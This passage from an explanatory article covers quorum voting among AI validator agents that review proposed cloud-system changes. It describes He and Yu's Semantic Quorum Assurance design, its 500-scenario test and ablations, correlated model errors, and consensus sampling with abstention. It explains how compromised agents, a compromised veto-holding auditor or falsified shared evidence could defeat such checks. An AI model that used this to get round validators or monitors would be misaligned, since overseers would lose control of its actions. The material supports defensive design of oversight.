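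If a company can put a limit on shared errors, ordinary quorum arithmetic extends to them. Let N be the number of agents, f the number that may be compromised and q the quorum. At most e honest agents wrongly approve the same bad proposal, and at most u honest agents fail to approve a good one. The quorum must meet three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that a bad proposal can't collect enough approvals.
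- 2q − N > f, so that two conflicting proposals can't both be approved.
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good proposal can still pass when the compromised agents stay silent.

The second condition is the familiar quorum overlap requirement. It doesn't involve e because a mistaken honest agent still votes only once, so it can help approve the wrong worker but not both workers.

| Compromised (f) | Honest agents wrong together (e) | Honest approvals missing (u) | Smallest group | Quorum |
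|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

The usual group of four agents can cope with one compromised agent and a mistake by one honest agent, but it may be unable to pass a good proposal if an honest agent abstains.

When one false record misleads every honest agent, e equals N − f. The first condition then requires q to exceed N, so no quorum is large enough.

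The limits e and u hold only with a stated probability, which a company must estimate from past cases with known answers. If the record is false 10% of the time and the company accepts at most a 5% risk, e has to cover the case where every agent is misled. Averages over past cases also don't reliably show how the agents will do under attack, because the attacker will look for the unusual case in which they fail together. He and Yu recommend measuring again about every 30 days, and immediately after a change of model, data source or tool.

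### Semantic Quorum Assurance: votes tied to a proposal and its evidence

An earlier design by the same researchers puts some of these ideas into a working system. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, built it for AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems, such as deleting files or granting access. Other agents, called validators, review each proposal before anything happens:

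1. **Propose.** An agent states the exact change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It attaches a signed record of what it observed, the tools it used and its reasons.
2. **Score.** A program rates the risk, which determines how many validators must review the proposal and how much approval it needs.
3. **Select.** A fixed rule chooses validators from a register. It limits how many may share a model family or a role, and how strongly the past errors of any two may be correlated.
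4. **Review.** Each validator works in an isolated environment where it can read the evidence and part of the system's current state but can't change anything.
5. **Vote.** The validator signs its decision together with a confidence score, its reasons, its identity and role, digests of the proposal and the evidence, and the number of the current period.
6. **Execute.** A separate gate repeats the selection, checks the signatures and the approval rule, and only then makes the change.

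Each signed vote therefore counts only for one proposal, one body of evidence and one period. The period number goes up after every change to the system, so an attacker can't reuse an approval from before the change. The gate repeats the selection of validators, so a compromised coordinator can't replace the chosen ones with others. The confidence score comes from the validator's record on earlier cases and other checks, not just its own claim, which avoids the worst weakness of CP-WBFT.

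The risk score starts with the largest of three numbers between 0 and 1: how much of the system the change affects, multiplied by the privileges it needs; how hard it is to reverse; and how sensitive the data is. The last two can be weighted. Access to payroll records might score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, so its risk score would start at 0.9, whereas the average would be 0.43. Old or incomplete evidence raises the score. Riskier proposals need more approval, from validators whose errors are less correlated.

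Some roles also have a veto. If the security auditor rejects a proposal with enough confidence, the proposal fails even if everyone else approves. An attacker therefore can't get a proposal approved just by persuading the majority, but an attacker who compromised the auditor could block any job.

The digests prove that the validators received the same evidence, but not that the evidence is true. The design gives every validator the same package, assembled by the agent that wants the change. Validators can compare the package with their own views of the system, but one control program collects all of those views. If that program reads a falsified database, the false data can reach every validator, even if they use different models.

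### The 500-scenario test

He and Yu tested the design on 500 proposals they generated from templates: 180 for managing clusters of machines, 160 for databases and 160 for access rights and network security. A program labelled each proposal by whether it would break a stated condition, and the two authors checked the labels. The set had 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous proposals. He and Yu based 96 of the unsafe ones on patterns in public incidents.

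They used 100 proposals to set the validators' weights, confidence scores and estimated correlations, and kept 400 for the test. After leaving out 30 ambiguous ones, they ran each of the other 370 five times, for 1,850 trials.

| Method | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed written rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing agent reviews itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several validators, one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
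| Full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% rate is about two approvals in 600 trials on unsafe proposals. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.8%, so the improvement is far too large to be chance. But the comparison favors the design, because the 18.5% figure comes from an agent checking its own work rather than from an independent reviewer. The third method used only the compact model, while the full design could also draw on two leading general-purpose models, so the gap reflects both stronger and more varied models. A fairer comparison would have tried several copies of the strongest model.

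Removing parts of the design one at a time gives some idea of what mattered:

| Change to the full design | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Confidence scores not used | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| No vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| No diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Generic instead of specialist roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

Giving the validators generic roles did about twice as much damage as dropping the diversity requirement, although He and Yu emphasise diversity. Telling a validator to look for a particular kind of danger may have helped more than using a different model. He and Yu call these results preliminary.

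Low-risk proposals went to two validators and took a median of 1.45 seconds. Medium-risk ones went to four and took 2.36 seconds, and high-risk ones went to seven and took 4.12 seconds. Average token use rose from about 8,100 to 82,700. He and Yu included human review only as an assumed delay, with a median of 12 minutes, and didn't measure how many unsafe proposals people would have approved.

The designers wrote the scenarios, the labels, the rival methods and the prompts, and ran the test themselves. They acknowledge that invented scenarios may leave out rare combinations of faults and that another organisation might label some scenarios differently. They planned to release the materials but withheld the names of the models from the paper. They designed the test to measure mistakes, and none of its four research questions covered a compromised validator or deliberately falsified evidence.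 The 0.3% figure therefore does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using models from different companies should reduce the shared blind spots that Reid and colleagues warn about, but those models may still have learned the same misconceptions. In a much older parallel cited by He and Yu, Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program could fail together. He and Yu also cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found more recently that polling language models on questions of truth sometimes did no better than a single answer and could reinforce shared misconceptions. Turkmen and colleagues likewise found that correlated errors limit the gain from a majority vote.

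To see how much this would matter for their design, He and Yu resampled the validators' results with different amounts of correlation between errors. The errors are independent at a correlation of 0 and fully coupled at 1.

| Correlation | Full design, unsafe proposals approved | One compact model, unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
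| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

The 0.3% in the main test lies between the first two rows, which suggests that the validators' errors there were only weakly correlated. That is encouraging for invented proposals with clear answers, but it doesn't carry over to text crafted to fool several models at once. The results with Qwen2 and Llama 3 show that models from different companies can fail on the same text almost every time.

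The design's limit on correlation between pairs can also miss errors shared by larger groups. Suppose each of three validators errs on 20% of proposals and the correlation between any two is zero, so each pair errs together on 4%. Those may be the same proposals for every pair, in which case all three err together on 4% of proposals, compared with 0.8% if their errors were fully independent. If a decision requires all three, this makes wrong approvals five times as common, and no check on pairs would reveal it. The company would have to record how often whole groups fail together, which takes many more past cases.

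### When the group should decline to decide

A cautious group can refuse to act when its members disagree. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed consensus sampling in 2025 to do this with models that can report the probability they assign to each answer. The method picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and is more likely to discard the answer if some of the other models assign it a low probability. In one round, the chance of returning a given answer equals the average of the k lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, where the user chooses k. If the method discards the answer, it can try again for a set number of rounds before abstaining.

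Suppose B and C each give X a probability of 0.8 and Y a probability of 0.2, while a compromised A gives Y a probability of 1. With k = 2, the method returns X with probability (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4, returns Y with probability (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, and abstains the remaining 40% of the time. Choosing one of the three models at random would give the job to Y 47% of the time.

In each round, the risk of a bad answer is at most the average risk of the k safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. Here they are B and C, whose average risk is 0.2. A second round would cut abstentions from 40% to 16% but raise the chance of returning Y from 20% to 28%. With k = 1, the method would never return X in this example, because A gives X zero probability.

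The same tradeoff applies to an ordinary vote. If the company requires all three honest agents to agree, and each is right 80% of the time, they reach a decision in 52% of votes and are right in 98.5% of those. The other 48% have to be decided another way. If a person spends 20 minutes on each undecided vote, 50 votes a day would leave 24 cases and eight hours of work.

Abstention doesn't help when a false record convinces every agent. With s = 0.1, the three agents would agree in about 57% of votes, but 19% of those decisions would be wrong, nearly all because of the record. Consensus sampling has the same limitation. If B and C also came to assign Y probability 1, it would always return Y and never abstain.

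The company could therefore use some of its checking time to compare unanimous votes with original documents instead of the shared database. In this example, checking three unanimous votes at random each day would find at least one wrong assignment on almost half of days. For payroll access, the company would do better to check the documents before the job begins.
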